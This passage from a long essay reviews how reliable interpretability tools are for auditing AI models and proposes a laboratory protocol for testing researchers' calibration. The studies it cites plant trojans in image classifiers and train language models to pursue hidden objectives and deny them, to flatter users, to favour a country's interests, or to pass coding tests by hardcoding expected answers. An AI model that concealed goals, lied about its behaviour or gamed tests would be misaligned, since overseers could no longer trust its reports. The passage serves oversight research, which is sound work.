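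Some supporters of SAEs disputed the results. One paper, mentioned in *Methodological disaster zone*, argued that SAEs could beat simple methods at steering. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accepted that SAEs may be worse when researchers already know which concept they want, but argued that they are better for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for, such as what makes people click on a headline.

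This distinction fits the evidence well, and Google DeepMind's team reached a similar view. But following it means using SAEs more for exploration, where feedback is weaker. Researchers looking for a known concept can count how often the tool misses it, but when they explore, they don't know what they have missed. They can still test a discovery on new data, for example by checking whether the concept predicts clicks on other headlines, so the quality of the feedback depends on whether they run this test.

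By late 2026, researchers still used SAEs but expected less of them than they had at first. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called them "a valuable tool" for studying safety-related behaviour, but said they were still unwieldy on long transcripts, because even a short transcript can produce thousands of active features. An experimental version reduces the number of active features by averaging over a whole turn of a conversation. A language model chose this version's features as the better full description of a turn 77% of the time, but it could identify a turn from them only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for ordinary features.

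Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the usefulness of SAEs depends on the task and the baseline. In one test of making a model answer in a chosen language, a simple direction in the activations scored 84.5 and an SAE-based one scored 42.3, although the two methods used different layers. Trust that varies by task is a good sign, since someone who was merely enthusiastic or disappointed would probably judge every use alike. However, this is published opinion, and nobody recorded how much individual researchers trusted the tools.

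Greater use of a tool is weak evidence that people have learned when to trust it. In August 2025, Potts wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that he still had no safety success story to point to. About a year later, NLAs were common in audits. The language-switching case may be the kind of success he wanted, but auditors could also have adopted NLAs because they are easy to read.

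### Which work can teach good judgment

Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for skilled intuition were reliable cues and enough quick, clear feedback to learn them. Interpretability work varies widely on both:

| Kind of work | Are there reliable cues? | What feedback do researchers get? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing tools on a task with known labels | Yes, for that task | Quick and clear |
| Predicting which texts activate a feature | Usually | Quick and clear, if they test new texts |
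| Predicting the effect of an intervention | Partly | Quick, but success and failure can both mislead |
| Reading an NLA for what the input text says | Yes, themes and repetition | Immediate |
| Reading an NLA for what the model believes | Unknown | Indirect, and rarely conclusive |
| Tracing odd behaviour to training data | Sometimes | Clear when the search succeeds, but slow and rare |

Researchers could become skilled at work that gives quick, clear feedback, provided they run the checks. With interventions, they can learn to predict what will happen without learning why. Reading a model's beliefs does not currently give quick or clear feedback, although a safety audit may depend on it most.

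NLA users face a particular difficulty because a single text can make claims about both the passage and what the model is thinking. It might say that a passage concerns Korean history and that the model suspects it is being tested. The reader can confirm the first claim in seconds, and doing so hundreds of times will make the tool feel familiar and dependable. But those checks don't test the second claim, which is written just as confidently.

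## What tests on models with known answers have shown

Nobody can look up what a model believed, but researchers can create cases in which they know what a tool should reveal. They have four main ways of doing this, and each leaves something out:

| Source of the right answer | What researchers know | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger planted in an image model | Which feature of an image causes a wrong label | Bugs that arise in ordinary training |
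| A behaviour trained into a language model | What the model does and tries to hide | How the behaviour would look if it had arisen by itself, and any other oddities in the model |
| A decision rule trained into a language model | Which inputs decide each answer | Behaviour that follows no simple rule |
| A measured change after someone edits a prompt | Whether the edit changes the behaviour | What happens inside the model, and causes that no edit can isolate |

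These tests show how much trust a tool deserves on a given kind of case. They mostly record the tool's accuracy and not researchers' confidence in it, so they can't show whether that confidence is calibrated.

### Triggers planted in image models

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 "trojans" in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. A trojan is a bug that makes the network give a wrong answer when a particular trigger is present. For some trojans, they pasted a small picture into one of every 3,000 training images and changed the label, so that the network learned, for example, to label any image with a smiley emoji as a bullfrog. For others, they redrew whole images in a style such as elephant skin. For the rest, they only relabelled photographs that already contained an everyday object, so that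 the network learned, for example, to label photographs containing a fork as cicadas.

They then tested nine tools that produce pictures of whatever pushes the network towards a chosen label. Each tool's pictures went to 100 people, and another 100 saw the pictures from all nine tools. For each trojan, participants picked the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

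No single tool helped people choose correctly more than half the time, and the best result was 49%. If everyone who failed to recognise a trigger guessed at random, the share who did recognise it was about

(0.49 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.125) = 0.42

None of the tools helped people find the style triggers, even though the elephant-skin trigger fooled the network every time. Even a completely reliable behaviour can fail to show up in a tool's output.

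Saliency maps had an easier task, because the researchers gave them images that already contained the trigger, which a good map should have highlighted. Most of the 16 saliency methods struggled to do better than a simple edge detector.

A year later, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, reported that a new tool had beaten the 49%. Entrants could also try to identify four secret triggers by any means they liked. Two of the five entries found all four:

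| Secret trigger | Wrong label it caused | Correct entries | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Lawn mower | 5 of 5 | None |
| Carrot | Drum | 3 of 5 | Barrel, basket |
| Chair | Coho salmon | 4 of 5 | White dog |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | 3 of 5 | Boxing gloves, Christmas tree |

Some of the wrong guesses make sense, since a barrel looks like a drum and boxing gloves go with a punching bag. The entrants may have seen what they expected to see, like the clinicians with their patients' drawings. But the network may also have learned from ordinary photographs to associate boxing gloves with punching bags. In that case the tool revealed a real association, but the guess counted as a mistake because the researchers only knew about the bugs they had planted.

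Other features of the test made the task easier. Participants knew that a trigger existed, and the survey listed the right answer among the options. Casper and colleagues add that trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, which could make them much easier to find than real bugs.

### Language models trained to hide a behaviour

Researchers can train a language model to have a particular goal or habit and to deny it. In an auditing game, people who don't know the secret then try to find it. The best-known example is a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Their model secretly aimed to do whatever the automated grader used in training would score highly. Three of the four teams discovered this goal, and some of the evidence came from SAE features.

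Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but this result is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. All four teams also investigated the same model. The team that failed could only send the model prompts and read its answers, so it could not use sparse autoencoders (SAEs). For the other three, SAEs were only one of several techniques, so the score doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed. A game like this can't be repeated with the same people because they now know the answer.

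In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided this by replacing the human teams with an AI agent, a language model that can use tools over many steps. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, quietly favouring Russia's interests, or passing coding tests by writing the expected answers into the program.

The researchers installed each behaviour in two ways, with chat transcripts that demonstrate it or with documents that describe it. The models readily confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to. One method used only examples of answers that don't reveal the behaviour, and the other also penalised confessions.

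The agent could chat with each model and use one extra tool. At the end, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model at all. It used a second language model to write many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text. For the five tools that read or change activations, the average effect depended on the training:

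| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Change in success compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples | +6.7 points |
| Demonstrations | Examples | Close to zero |
| Documents | Examples and penalties | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Examples and penalties | −3.8 points |

Some tools surfaced useful evidence but still didn't help the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call a "tool-to-agent gap". Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool. For instance, it didn't use plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. In other runs the tool misled the agent. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these. Steering lowered overall success to 22.3%.

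The agent also failed to draw conclusions from good evidence. In the models that cheated on coding tests, the SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never tried the specific situation that would have exposed the cheating. A human expert or a more capable agent might do better.

A tool's clear success can be misleading if the tool isn't compared with others. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with SAE features. Activation oracles led to success in 14 runs, and two tools that only generate prompts did so in 15. Someone who saw only the figures for chat and SAE features would probably conclude that SAEs are the right tool for this behaviour.

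### Models that follow a known decision rule

A hidden behaviour such as flattery is hard to define exactly, so a judge has to decide whether a guess is close enough. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training 720 small language models to follow exact rules. Each model received ten facts and answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a car. Its rule was a decision tree that used one to four of the facts, for example "yes if the price is low and the colour is red".

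Zhong and colleagues also controlled what the models would say about themselves. A third of them learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a confident explanation based on irrelevant facts, and a third learned no explanation. An AI agent saw ten of a model's answers, usually with the output of one tool, and had to predict its answers to 90 other questions:

| What the agent had besides the ten answers | Models with no explanation | Models with a true explanation | Models with a false explanation |
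|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Attribution graph | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching estimates how strongly each input influenced the model's answer, and the logit lens translates activations into the words they make most likely. Asking the model about itself worked best when it answered truthfully. When it didn't, only relevance patching and a related method for measuring influence reliably helped, by about three to five percentage points.

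The researchers then found that whether a fact belonged to the model's rule explained 56% of the variation in relevance patching scores, but only about 2% of the variation in logit lens scores. The logit lens scores depended much more on which fact was being scored, so a fact such as the car's colour could score highly whether or not the model used it. Someone reading that output would learn what the question was about and could easily mistake this for how the model decided.

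Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on how much any tool can help. Let D be the answers the agent has seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new question and Y the model's answer to it. Acc* is the accuracy of an ideal predictor:

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The term I measures how much the tool's output reveals about Y beyond what the agent could work out from D, V and X. Output that reveals nothing new can't improve accuracy, however detailed it looks. The zero on the left means that more evidence never makes an ideal reader less accurate, but it can make a real reader less accurate. In the table, the attribution graphs lowered the agent's accuracy in two of the three columns.

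The exact rules make these tests less realistic. Few behaviours that worry safety researchers depend on four labelled facts, and the models had only two billion parameters. The inputs also suit relevance patching unusually well, because each fact has a name, unlike a region of a photograph.

### Measured effects of editing a prompt

In all these tests, researchers planted the behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour that had arisen by itself. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real users. An AI agent picks out strange responses, edits the prompt to test possible causes, and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.

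In one case, a piece of code had inputs named "max" and "min", and the model Gemma 3 27B described the code's output wrongly in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30. It had apparently relied on what the names suggested instead of working through the arithmetic.

The researchers turned such results into a test of interpretability tools. A second agent read the original conversation and estimated the probability that a certain edit would change the behaviour substantially. It could also question an activation oracle, read an NLA's text or look up SAE features. It could not run the edit or intervene on the model, since that would more or less have given it the answer. The scores below measure discrimination, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

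| Agent | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's score, and Gemini did much worse with the NLA. More tool calls and different settings didn't help, and neither did a night of automated attempts to improve the instructions. The team had little reason to want this result, since Karvonen led the work on activation oracles and the other three authors helped develop NLAs.

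The agents did take notice of what they read. With the NLA, Opus changed its answer on roughly one claim in eight, usually to "this edit will have no effect". Its accuracy on edits that mattered fell from 73% to 63%, and its accuracy on edits that didn't matter rose from 74% to 81%. The formulas for d′ and c, used earlier for radiologists, show what kind of change this was:

| | Said the edit mattered when it did | Said the edit mattered when it did not | d′ | c |
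|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 73% | 26% | 1.26 | 0.02 |
| With NLA | 63% | 19% | 1.21 | 0.27 |

The NLA made Opus less likely to report that an edit mattered, but no better at identifying the edits that did. A human reader whose judgments changed in the same way might well feel more careful and better informed.

One of the failures shows how a sensible text can mislead. A user asked what goals streamers on the video site Twitch set for themselves, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. The NLA's texts at that point were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the agent concluded that Gemma had thought of a famous example. Gemma had actually copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and it stopped using the name when the researchers changed that setting. The agent's estimate of the probability that this edit would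 matter fell from slightly over 50% before it read the NLA's texts to 32% afterwards.

In another case, the NLA helped the agent work out why Gemma had given a wrong explanation of some code. The NLA's texts repeated the explanation at every word without referring to the surrounding code, and the agent correctly inferred that Gemma had memorised the explanation.

Anyone with access to the model can see the effect of an edit by making it, so predicting the effect is not useful in itself. Karvonen and colleagues regard their test as a substitute for questions that nobody can check, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested influenced a model. They consider failure on the easier questions a bad sign for the harder ones. But the two kinds of question could differ, because the conversation already contained good clues for many of the edits, which left the tools less to add. A model's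 unspoken suspicions might leave no clues there.

A common defence of these tools is that researchers can use them to find possible explanations and then test those by other means. Karvonen and colleagues also examined this defence, using four cases from the original work on NLAs, including the switch to Russian, the rigged calculator and the planned rhyme. They described each behaviour without its cause and asked two older Claude models for their five best guesses. In every case, the explanation researchers had found with the NLA was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time, and usually 100% of the time.

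The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have influenced what they mentioned. A list of guesses also doesn't show which one to pursue. The result still matters for trust because these cases are among the NLA's best-known successes. A researcher who credits the tool with the discovery should ask whether they would have thought of the same explanation without it.

### Why planted behaviours are easier to find

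The same kinds of tools had helped in auditing games. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this is because a planted behaviour often leaves something in the activations that doesn't belong there. For example, if a model has learned to keep a word secret, a researcher can look at which concepts are active as it begins to answer and pick one that doesn't appear in the prompt.

This doesn't work for the code with "max" and "min", because the cause is in the prompt. A tool that describes the activations will mention the names along with everything else in the prompt, without identifying them as the reason for the mistake. Of 479 edits that changed Gemma's behaviour, only three had the causal link explicitly stated in the NLA texts that the agent read.

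However, the auditing games and CHIVE differ in the type of question asked as well as in the origin of the behaviour. In the games, the investigator asks what the model is hiding, while in CHIVE, the agent asks whether a particular part of the prompt matters. Pando helps to separate these two explanations because its rules were planted, but the agent had to work out which facts decided the answer. SAEs and attribution graphs didn't help there either, so the type of question probably matters as well as whether someone planted the behaviour. The methods that did help in Pando measure influence directly, and CHIVE didn't test them.

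Results also depend on how researchers plant the behaviour. For *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The quirk was still much easier to find with the tools in some models than in others, and no simple rule predicted which.

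One method mixed the quirk into the data for a normal stage of the model's training, which is closer to how a real model might acquire one. Models trained this way were often harder to interpret than those that learned the quirk in a separate step afterwards, and models that learned it by imitating another model's answers were generally much harder still. SAEs revealed so little that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of their main results.

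In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue that planting a behaviour in a model can damage it in other ways. The Pando models they re-examined scored about 14% lower than the original model on ordinary conversation, and a judge could easily tell their written reasoning from the original's. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with a gentler method. Where this restored more of a model's general abilities, the logit lens also tended to become more useful, which suggests that realistic models are not always harder to read. Some of the tools' poor results in Pando may therefore be due to this damage.

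They found the same link in 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, where the logit lens revealed a model's quirk better the more general knowledge the model had kept. They gave a third set of models biases in medical reasoning. Models biased by patients' race revealed more of the bias if they had kept more medical knowledge, but models biased by gender revealed less if they had stayed better at conversation. These results are correlations, and they offer no simple way to convert a tool's score on planted behaviours into an expected score on natural ones.

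### Trust earned on planted cases

Suppose a researcher practises on planted behaviours, gets 80% of readings right and learns to be 80% confident. If they then get only 55% right on natural behaviours but stay 80% confident, they are overconfident by 25 percentage points. Real feedback made them well calibrated on planted behaviours, but that calibration didn't carry over to natural ones.

The researcher may also become worse at telling correct readings from incorrect ones if they relied on a cue that no longer works. On planted models, they could learn to trust readings that mention something absent from the prompt and doubt the rest. This habit could make them reject the correct reading when the cause is in the prompt.

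The AuditBench results show how easily two auditors could draw opposite conclusions from their own experience. One who had practised on models that learned from documents, and were taught not to confess through examples alone, would find that looking at activations helps, while one who had practised on the models trained with penalties would find that it wastes time. Each could be well calibrated on their own cases and wrong about the other's. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark built on one kind of training can create "false confidence" for this reason.

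Failure on planted cases is arguably more informative than success, since most researchers suspect that planted behaviours are easier to find than natural ones. A tool that misses a strong planted behaviour is unlikely to find a faint natural one. But a good tool can also fail because the model is damaged. Casper and colleagues were also unsure how much failure on their test should count against a tool.

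Some of what researchers learn from planted cases should still be useful in natural ones. They can find out that a tool tends to repeat the topic of the prompt, or that steering a model towards honesty can produce false confessions. These faults come from the tool, so they are likely to appear in natural cases too. A tool's success rate is less likely to carry over, because it depends much more on the cases.

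### When agents do the reading

In most of the recent tests, an AI agent read the tool's output, and laboratories have good reason to do the same. According to *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, a researcher may need one or two hours to annotate a single graph, while a language model can do it for about five to sixty cents. Researchers who used to interpret graphs themselves may then read an agent's conclusions instead, which means trusting the agent as well as the tool.

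An agent's report can be wrong because the tool missed the right evidence or because the agent misread it. If the tool finds the right evidence in 80% of cases and the agent interprets it correctly in 70% of those, only 56% of the reports will be right for the right reason. A person who sees only the report can't distinguish the two failures, and may lose trust in a good tool or keep trusting an agent that misreads evidence. They may also get less of the practice at reading raw output that they would need to tell which step failed.

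It is also hard to tell how good the agents are. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to explain what individual components do in six mechanisms that human researchers had already analysed. The agent initially looked nearly as good as the experts because its explanations often matched the published ones, but the underlying model had apparently memorised at least one of those analyses and could guess others from superficial clues. An agent that chose its own experiments, making about 14 tool calls per component, did no better overall than a model that received a fixed set of results and answered once.

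The published explanations weren't always right. Researchers had described one component as attending to the previous word, but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous word in only 42% of cases. An agent graded against the experts' description would have lost a point for noticing the problem. Haklay and colleagues propose testing whether components with similar descriptions can replace each other in the model, which doesn't rely on experts.

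Language models often do the scoring as well, and they can favour their own work. To guard against this, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses two different models to grade each explanation and counts the lower grade. Two people then grade a sample without knowing which agent wrote each explanation, so that the researchers can compare the models' grades with the human grades.

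In work on annotating graphs, automatic labels were about as good as human ones on one measure and better on another. But both measures were based on whether a language model could match a label to its examples, and a label can pass that test while being too vague to explain anything. On arithmetic problems, the automatic labels were too coarse to capture what researchers already knew about the mechanism.

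The same project also shows how agents can change which results researchers see. One language model annotated 1,000 graphs, and another picked the ten most interesting for the researchers to review. The researchers found two of the ten worth reporting. This is an efficient way to look for surprises, but a researcher who works like this for months will see only the most striking 1% of graphs and have little idea how often the labels on the other 99% are wrong, or which interesting graphs the model missed.

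Agents have an advantage over human readers because they can repeat an investigation without remembering the last one. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times per model with each tool. A laboratory can therefore measure an agent's success rate on cases with known answers and report it next to the agent's conclusions, which is hard to do for a human colleague.

The 58% in AuditBench is the share of runs in which at least one of the agent's ten guesses was right, so a person who acted only on the agent's top guess should expect to be right less often. The figure applies to one agent, one tool and a mix of planted behaviours, so a new version of the agent would need a new figure. Until the laboratory measures it, people will probably trust the new agent as much as they trusted the old one.

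## How a laboratory could test its interpreters over time

People, unlike AI agents, remember the cases they have seen, so a laboratory measuring their success rate has to give them new cases of the same kind several times a year. No one seems to have done this with interpretability researchers yet. A reasonable design would take its cases from the tests on models with known answers, and much of its method from professions that already test their members.

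The closest precedent comes from fingerprint examiners, who judge whether a print from a crime scene matches one on file. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners about seven months after a first test. Each examiner compared 25 pairs of prints without being told they had seen them before. The examiners repeated about 90% of their decisions, and the rate at which they wrongly ruled out a match did not change significantly.

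These examiners had not learned their results on the first test, and they stated no probabilities. The study therefore shows that experts' judgments can be fairly stable over months, but not whether their confidence was justified or how it changed. A laboratory studying how trust changes would have to measure both.

### What happens in a session

Researchers take the test before they first use the tool in their own work, and again after about three, six and twelve months. The cases are sealed, meaning only someone outside the team knows the answers. For each case, the researcher reads a transcript and usually the tool's output, then answers a yes-or-no question about the model. They then state how likely their answer is to be right, from 50% to 100%, and can't change it afterwards.

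Asking for a probability avoids a dispute about how to count "inconclusive" answers. *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* (Kukucka, 2022) discusses a study in which 86 handwriting examiners made 3,713 decisions about samples by different writers. They wrongly attributed the samples to the same writer 114 times, which is an error rate of 3.1% if inconclusive decisions are counted in the total and 3.6% if they are excluded. In the proposed test, a researcher who has no idea answers 50%, and the scoring takes account of that answer.

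A session might have 90 cases, of which 60 look like this:

| Case | Question | Right answer | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a planted behaviour | Did someone train this habit into the model? | Yes | 12 |
| Untouched model | Did someone train this habit into the model? | No | 12 |
| Natural behaviour and an edit that matters | Will this edit to the prompt change the behaviour? | Yes | 10 |
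| Natural behaviour and an edit that does not matter | Will this edit to the prompt change the behaviour? | No | 10 |
| Feature of a trained network with its own label | Is the network trained, and is this the feature's own label? | Yes | 8 |
| Feature of a random network, or a shuffled label | Is the network trained, and is this the feature's own label? | No | 8 |

The untouched models, random networks and shuffled labels are blanks, which contain nothing for the researcher to find. Without them, a researcher who sees deception in every model would get a perfect score on every model that deceives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several alternatives to a fully random network, such as randomising only one block of layers or using a copy saved partway through training. A partly trained copy would probably produce more natural output than a random network, so it would be harder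 to recognise as a blank.

For the natural behaviours, the laboratory could use the method of Karvonen and colleagues, who counted an edit as mattering if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as not mattering if the change was 15 points or less. They left out edits in between, which makes the answers clear but omits the ambiguous cases found in real work. The edits that don't matter are still plausible wrong answers, because the investigating agent had considered each of them promising enough to test.

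An investigation costs about $1 to $2 and yields up to four questions, so a year's supply of replacement cases should cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

Planted behaviours are harder to keep unfamiliar to researchers. The 56 models built by Sheshadri and colleagues share only 14 behaviours, and a researcher who has seen them all could start guessing from the list, so the laboratory would have to keep inventing new ones. It should also keep the models used to build the tool out of the test, much as Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of theirs for tool development.

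In this mix, half of the right answers are "yes", whereas a real audit may find deception rarely or never. The proportion should stay the same in every session, because a change could shift people's criterion for answering "yes", and the researchers being tested should not know the proportion. *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) describes a large study that took the same precaution. Each examiner received 20 matching and 80 non-matching pairs of fingerprints without knowing the ratio, and could not skip any.

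### Missing and swapped outputs

The other 30 cases, also a mix of planted, untouched and natural ones, are for comparison. In 15 of them, the researcher sees only the transcript. The agents that Karvonen and colleagues tested predicted the effects of edits well from the conversation alone, and much of human researchers' success may also come from reading it. If researchers do as well without the tool, their accuracy with it is no reason to trust it.

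In the last 15 cases, the organisers secretly replace the tool's output with output from another case. The two cases should be similar, for example two coding tasks, so that the swap isn't obvious. If researchers are as confident with swapped output as with genuine output, they are probably responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

Each comparison case should appear with genuine output for some researchers, swapped output for others and no output for the rest. Otherwise, the cases in one condition might be easier than those in another. Four sessions of 90 cases require 360 cases, and a random schedule can assign them to sessions so that each researcher sees each case once and no session is easier on average.

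At the end of a session, researchers also name the ten readings they would check if they had time. Nobody runs these checks, because the results would give the researchers feedback. The picks measure reliance, which confidence ratings may not capture. A researcher who is right on 70% of the 60 main cases has made 18 mistakes, and ten random picks would include about three of them. If the researcher's own picks include six, the researcher has a useful sense of which readings need checking.

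### Repeated cases and feedback

The laboratory should repeat a few extra cases later with different names and wording, because a story about a model is easier to remember than a fingerprint. To interpret the results, it needs to know how much people's judgments vary from week to week. In the first fingerprint test, examiners sometimes saw the same crime-scene print twice, typically about a week apart. They gave the same answer on whether the print was good enough to identify someone 92.2% of the time, compared with 89.7% after seven months, so most of the inconsistency appeared within days. If researchers change one reading in ten after half a year, the changes don't necessarily show that they have learned anything.

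Repeats can also show which mistakes persist. When examiners looked again at 226 matches they had wrongly ruled out, they ruled out 68 (30%) again. Ulery and colleagues estimate that a different examiner would have made the same mistake 19% of the time, so asking a colleague catches more of these errors than checking one's own work. Examiners' difficulty ratings predicted fairly well which correct decisions they would repeat, but not which of these mistakes they would repeat. A researcher who repeats a mistake just as confidently as before may have an entrenched belief, though one repeat is weak evidence of that.

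The laboratory can test whether feedback prevents drift by randomly assigning half of the researchers to receive it. Between sessions, everyone works through the same practice cases, but only the feedback group learns the answers. The laboratory keeps practice and test cases separate, as Staal and colleagues did with medical interns, so the test answers stay secret. Each person should stay in one group all year, because participants in Lyu and colleagues' experiment carried their criterion from a block with feedback into one without it. Colleagues will still talk, however, and anything the group without feedback overhears will make feedback look less effective than it is.

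### Scoring the answers

A standard score for probabilities is the Brier score, the mean of

(probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. For someone who is right 70% of the time, the result depends on the confidence they state:

| Stated confidence | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.9 | 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 | 0.25 |
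| Always 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.25 | 0.25 |

The overconfident researcher scores no better than one who claims to know nothing. Exaggerated modesty doesn't help either. If a person's chance of being right is r and they state p, their expected score is

r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p² = (p − r)² + r(1 − r)

The last term doesn't depend on p, so the best strategy is to state r, one's honest estimate.

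The score also improves with discrimination. Anna and Ben, the two invented researchers from the discussion of calibration, were equally accurate and equally well calibrated, but Anna scored 0.21 and Ben 0.15 because he was less confident about most of his mistakes.

A better score can come from better calibration, better discrimination or higher accuracy, so the laboratory should report these separately. A calibration curve groups answers by stated confidence and plots the share that were right in each group. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. If only 70% of the answers given at 90% confidence are right, the curve lies 20 points below the diagonal at that point.

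One person's curve from one session is too rough to interpret. If a point on the curve is based on 12 answers of a kind the person gets right 70% of the time, its standard error is 13 percentage points. The laboratory can draw useful curves by pooling answers from a whole group of people, or from one person over several sessions.

### How many people and cases

For n independent answers, the standard error of the share correct is

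√(r(1 − r) / n)

If r is 70%, the standard error for one person's 60 main cases is 5.9 percentage points. For twenty people with 60 cases each, it would be 1.3 points if all 1,200 answers were independent. The answers won't be independent, because some people are better than others and some cases are harder.

Error rates in forensic studies can differ greatly between examiners. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, analysed 14,224 responses from 156 fingerprint examiners. Only 0.2% of responses to non-matching pairs were false identifications, and a single examiner made most of them. Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, also found that a small number of their 173 examiners made most of the errors in 8,640 comparisons. After allowing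 for this, the researchers estimated the false-positive rate for bullets at 0.66%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.31% to 1.42%. An error rate can remain rather uncertain even after thousands of responses if a few people make most of the errors.

To allow for clustering, multiply the standard error by

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ₁ + (k − 1)ρ₂)

where m is the number of cases per person and k the number of people per case. The correlations ρ₁ and ρ₂ describe how alike the results are for answers by the same person and for answers to the same case. The values here, 0.05 and 0.2, are guesses that the first session would replace:

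| Twenty people with 60 cases each | Standard error |
|---|---|
| All answers independent | 1.3 points |
| People differ in skill | 2.6 points |
| People differ, and all see the same 60 uneven cases | 3.7 points |
| People differ, and each case reaches about three of them | 2.8 points |

Dividing a larger pool of cases among the group therefore removes most of the extra error from uneven cases. The error from differences in skill averages out only with more people, so giving each person more cases would not reduce it much.

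Changes over time are easier to measure for the group than for an individual. Comparing each person with their own earlier result removes lasting differences between people. But one person's change between two sessions has a standard error of about 8.4 points, so a colleague whose accuracy rises by ten points may just have been lucky.

The comparison between feedback groups is the weakest part of the design. If individual changes have a standard deviation of ten points, the difference between two groups of ten people has a standard error of 4.5 points. The laboratory could be reasonably sure that feedback had an effect only if the groups differed by roughly nine points or more. Several laboratories would have to pool their results to detect a smaller difference.

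### Which results would mean what

The following invented figures show how a group of researchers might change over a year (for discrimination, 0.5 is chance):

| | Share correct | Mean confidence | Discrimination | Confidence with swapped output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 65% → 78% | 75% → 79% | 0.60 → 0.72 | 72% → 60% |
| Entrenchment | 65% → 66% | 75% → 88% | 0.60 → 0.59 | 72% → 86% |
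| Disuse | 65% → 66% | 75% → 58% | 0.60 → 0.60 | 72% → 57% |
| Change of criterion | 65% → 65% | 75% → 76% | 0.60 → 0.61 | 72% → 72% |

In the first row, the researchers have become more accurate and more often notice when swapped output doesn't fit. If their accuracy has risen just as much on cases without the tool, they have become better at understanding models in general, and the tool didn't cause the improvement. If their accuracy has risen on planted behaviours but not on natural ones, they may mainly have learned what planted behaviours look like.

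The second row shows trust drift, since confidence has risen by 13 points and accuracy by one. To call it entrenchment, the laboratory also needs evidence that the confidence persists after correction, which the feedback group can provide. If that group's confidence falls once its members see their mistakes, the other group has probably drifted because it didn't have this information. If it stays at 88% after months of corrections, the belief is entrenched.

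A researcher who shows low confidence in the tool during the test may still use it, so the laboratory has to check its usage logs too. It should also keep testing people who have stopped using the tool, so that their absence doesn't raise the average.

A change in a researcher's criterion for suspecting a model is easy to miss because it hardly affects the figures in the table. Suppose a researcher at first recognises 6 of the 12 planted behaviours and wrongly suspects 2 of the 12 untouched models. A year later, they recognise 9 and wrongly suspect 5. They are right on 16 of the 24 models both times, so the laboratory has to report results for planted behaviours and untouched models separately to show the change.

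### Consent and debriefing

Secretly swapping outputs deceives researchers, so they must agree to it beforehand. The laboratory can tell them in the consent form that some outputs will be misleading, but not which ones or how many. This warning will probably make people more suspicious than usual, so the test may underestimate over-reliance in daily work.

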